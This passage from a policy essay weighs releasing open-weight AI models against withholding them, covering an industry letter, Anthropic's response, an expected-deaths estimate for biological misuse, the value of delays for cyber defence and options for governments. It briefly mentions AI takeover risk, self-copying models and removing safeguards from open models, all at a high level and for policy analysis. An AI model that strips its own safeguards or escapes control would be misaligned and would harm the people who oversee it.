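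The signatories argue that open weights let schools, hospitals and small companies build on advanced AI without paying for the most expensive models or depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They point out that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They accept that nobody can control weights after release, but want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

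That standard suits a product that its maker can withdraw, but released weights cannot be recalled. By the time harm demonstrates the danger, it is too late to withhold them. The argument that open weights help defenders is stronger, since Hugging Face's staff needed an open model when hosted ones refused to help them investigate an attack. However, this example shows only that defenders benefit, not that they benefit more than attackers do.

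Three days later, Anthropic published a response from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agreed with much of the letter and denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. Stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

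Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. Amodei disputed that wide access favours defenders in biology, arguing that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case.

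The companies in this argument have a commercial interest in its outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on, and many other signatories host open models or build products on them. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) raised the question of whether the signatories' support was genuine. The companies' motives may affect how confident they are in their arguments, but not whether those arguments are sound.

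#### Would restriction push people out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative moves their use to places where nobody can supervise it, because people would turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and hosting companies in other countries. The paper cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

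Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that misuse rises as a result. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot to write a report isn't planning an attack. An attacker with a private copy of an open model is already hidden from monitoring, so a restriction can't make that person much harder to detect. Gomes's argument applies better to honest users, particularly in poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For many of the rest, a small downloaded model is the most practical way to have any control over the AI they use.

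Gomes would build the controls into the chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on hardware that regularly provides proof that it complies with the rules. This could restore some detection without restricting who may have the weights. But it would take years, because existing chips would keep working without such controls, and a handful of manufacturers would have to cooperate.

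#### Concentrated power

Withholding weights leaves decisions about powerful AI with the companies and governments that control access. According to an October 2026 article on newsroomamerica.com, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) similarly warns that gatekeepers could limit access unfairly.

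The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide made this concern concrete. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable lost it overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge against that kind of loss.

An open model can serve as a hedge without being the best in the world. If a developer withholds only its most capable models, a hospital still has a fallback that is some months or a year behind. Open weights are free, but the hardware recommended for running Kimi K3 privately costs millions of dollars, which limits how evenly they spread power. But a group with sole control of much better AI might use even a short lead to gain a lasting advantage. Amodei worries mainly about an authoritarian government gaining such a lead by building the strongest models, perhaps in secret. Neither releasing nor withholding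 American weights would prevent that.

### An estimate of deaths from biological misuse

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate D for biology. He thought that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would lead to about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded hosted models had that ability. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, because nearly every year would pass without a pandemic caused by these weapons, but in a rare year one would kill millions.

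Greenblatt took COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, as the model for such a pandemic, and put the added chance of one at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Those figures give

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000

deaths a year, so the other 70,000 must come from a higher chance or from worse pandemics. A chance of 0.33% would be enough, as would a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that killed 100 million people on average. Greenblatt mentions reasons to expect both. Pandemics vary enormously in how many people they kill, and one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings seem to. But Greenblatt doesn't give a figure for either effect, so the total is more a judgement than the result of a calculation. Greenblatt calls it very uncertain and says that it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

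The estimate is hard to test against experience, because even at 0.33% a year there would be about a 97% chance of getting through a decade without such a pandemic. The necessary kind of model may already exist. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the dual-use biology requests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Doing well on such tasks doesn't show that a model can help an amateur succeed in a laboratory. And if one model of this kind is already public, releasing another adds risk only through what it does better.

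#### Why Greenblatt didn't campaign against release

Greenblatt valued the expected deaths and economic damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were as large. By that comparison, releasing the models would be a mistake. Yet Greenblatt advised people who worry most about AI escaping human control not to campaign against their release.

The reason is that open weights may reduce that larger danger. Researchers outside AI companies can study an open model's internal workings and retrain it however they like, which helps them learn how to make later systems safe. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt added that fighting the many influential supporters of open models would be politically damaging. But Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for release either, because many people would die and the benefit is uncertain.

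The conclusion depends on Greenblatt's estimate of the larger danger. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30%, and expected deaths from this and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights would need to lower this toll by only 0.006% to make up for 100,000 deaths. Nobody can measure an effect so small or be sure of its direction, because open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, as Greenblatt accepts, and this could bring the danger closer. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely should conclude that the deaths outweigh the benefit. Someone who thinks AI companies could give safety researchers enough access without publishing weights might conclude the same, and Greenblatt agrees that such access would make open weights much less valuable.

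Greenblatt also expected to start opposing open-weight releases once models could greatly speed up AI research (perhaps making progress in AI methods 1.5 times as fast) or could copy themselves and survive without human help. AI companies have since moved closer to the research threshold. By August 2026, Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool, according to Willison. Greenblatt's 2025 advice may therefore not apply to the best models of late 2026.

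### What a delay of months can buy

A delay helps most when defenders can use the model before attackers can. In cyber defence, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws. Suppose a new model would let attackers exploit a set of flaws, and defenders with early access find and fix half of those remaining every two months. The table shows how much of the original exposure is left when the weights are released.

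| Defenders' head start | Exposure left if everyone installs the fixes | Exposure left if a fifth of systems never get them |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 88% | 91% |
| 4 months | 25% | 40% |
| 7 months | 9% | 27% |

The delay in the first row is about as long as Z.ai waited to release the GLM-5.3 weights after announcing the model on 14 August. The delay in the second is close to the head start Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview. The halving time is invented, and real defenders may be slower. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) stresses that defenders can fix only so many flaws at once, so a model that finds thousands can leave them with a backlog. In that case, paying people to write and install fixes would protect more systems than another month of delay.

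Other developers limit how long one company's restraint can last. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that a second company's model did about equally well on expert hacking tasks, scoring 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes from this that restrictions gain time against particular attacks on particular products, but less time against the general ability. The second model was also closed, so its developer could still guard it. The more relevant limit is the release of an equally good open model, which did not happen until August.

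In biology, four months is too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, let alone stockpile protective equipment for a whole population. Software that screens DNA orders can improve faster, but the American rules that require such screening for federally funded laboratories do not take full effect until October 2027. A model release postponed from December 2026 to April 2027 would still come before then.

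A delay shortens the time people are at risk, even if defences don't improve. If Greenblatt's estimate were right, holding back the first such model for four months would prevent about 33,000 expected deaths. It would also postpone the benefits, as in the formula at the start of this section. In biology, a longer delay also gives vaccine makers and screening companies time to reduce the harm in every later year.

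### Five possible rules

| Rule | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing by itself | Relies entirely on other defences, such as DNA screening |
| Testing before release | The release of dangerous models that nobody has checked | Achieves little unless something happens to a model that fails |
| Delayed release | Attacks on flaws that defenders can fix in time | Does little where defence takes years |
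| Tiered release | Public copies of the most dangerous models | Somebody has to draw the line and keep moving it |
| Ban | Legal releases in countries that enforce it | Loses the benefits and doesn't bind other countries |

The Kimi K3 assessment shows that a government can do some testing before a model's weights are released without delaying the developer for long. The institutes published results within a week of the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. But Kimi K3's hosting setup limited them to a selection of hacking tests. A test of an open model should also include attempts to remove its safeguards, because some users will remove them.

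Amodei's statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If its developer may publish the weights anyway, testing only informs the public. If the developer may not, the test amounts to a ban on the most dangerous open models, a much stronger rule than "tests, not bans" suggests. That rule would still be fairer than a ban on all open weights, because a developer could pass by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

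A tiered rule would keep most models open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers and would withhold downloadable weights only for models in the highest. The boundary of that tier is hard to set. If it is a fixed level of ability, more and more models will cross it as the technology improves. If the top tier includes only the best current models, a model that was too dangerous to release in spring becomes acceptable in autumn merely because a better one exists. That can make sense for hacking if defenders have used the time to strengthen their defenses, but not for a model that helps people start pandemics, because that danger doesn't shrink when a newer model appears.

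Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, delayed releasing the weights, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. But the 11-day delay left very little time for repairs. Restrictions on Z.ai's own service also don't apply to people who have the weights, and the simple tricks that Anthropic tried would get many of them past the remaining refusals.

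Different rules therefore suit hacking and biology. For hacking, delaying the release of weights by several months while giving defenders wide access keeps most of the benefits of open weights, and it reduces the harm if defenders install their fixes. For biology, the case for withholding weights is much stronger once tests show that a model gives amateurs substantial help, because the harm could be enormous and defences improve slowly. The developer could still offer such a model on its own servers, or publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. This judgement would change if universal DNA screening made the model's help much less useful, or if another open model already gave the same help.

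### What governments can do

No single government can enforce any of these rules everywhere. The leading open-weight models come from China, while the leading closed ones come from the United States.

American officials have considered measures against open models without settling on a general rule. They considered restrictions on Chinese models in July, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be weighing regulation of open models. Amodei said the administration had moved towards testing. The government could require tests of American developers and forbid American cloud companies to host a model that fails. This would stop some customers from renting a ready-made service, but it wouldn't remove copies from private computers or stop foreign companies from publishing new models.

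The European Union has broader legal powers. Gomes explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which places extra duties on the developer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A large company that sells in Europe has reason to comply. Gomes also notes that removing a model's safeguards takes far too little computing to trigger any duties under the Act. The computing threshold also does not directly measure danger, so a small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below it.

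China's government could do more than any other to slow dangerous open releases, since it has authority over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and gives other open-source exports a simpler licensing process. That process could still let officials examine a new model before its weights leave the country. It is unclear whether they would hold back a model like GLM-5.3, because the draft also serves China's rivalry with the United States, and popular open models extend Chinese influence abroad.

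Amodei thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten its own people too. An agreement limited to biology would leave models capable of hacking unrestricted, but it would cover the harm that takes defenders longest to repair. It would also require less of each government than a general rule on open weights, because a developer could remove the dangerous biology and still publish the rest of the model.
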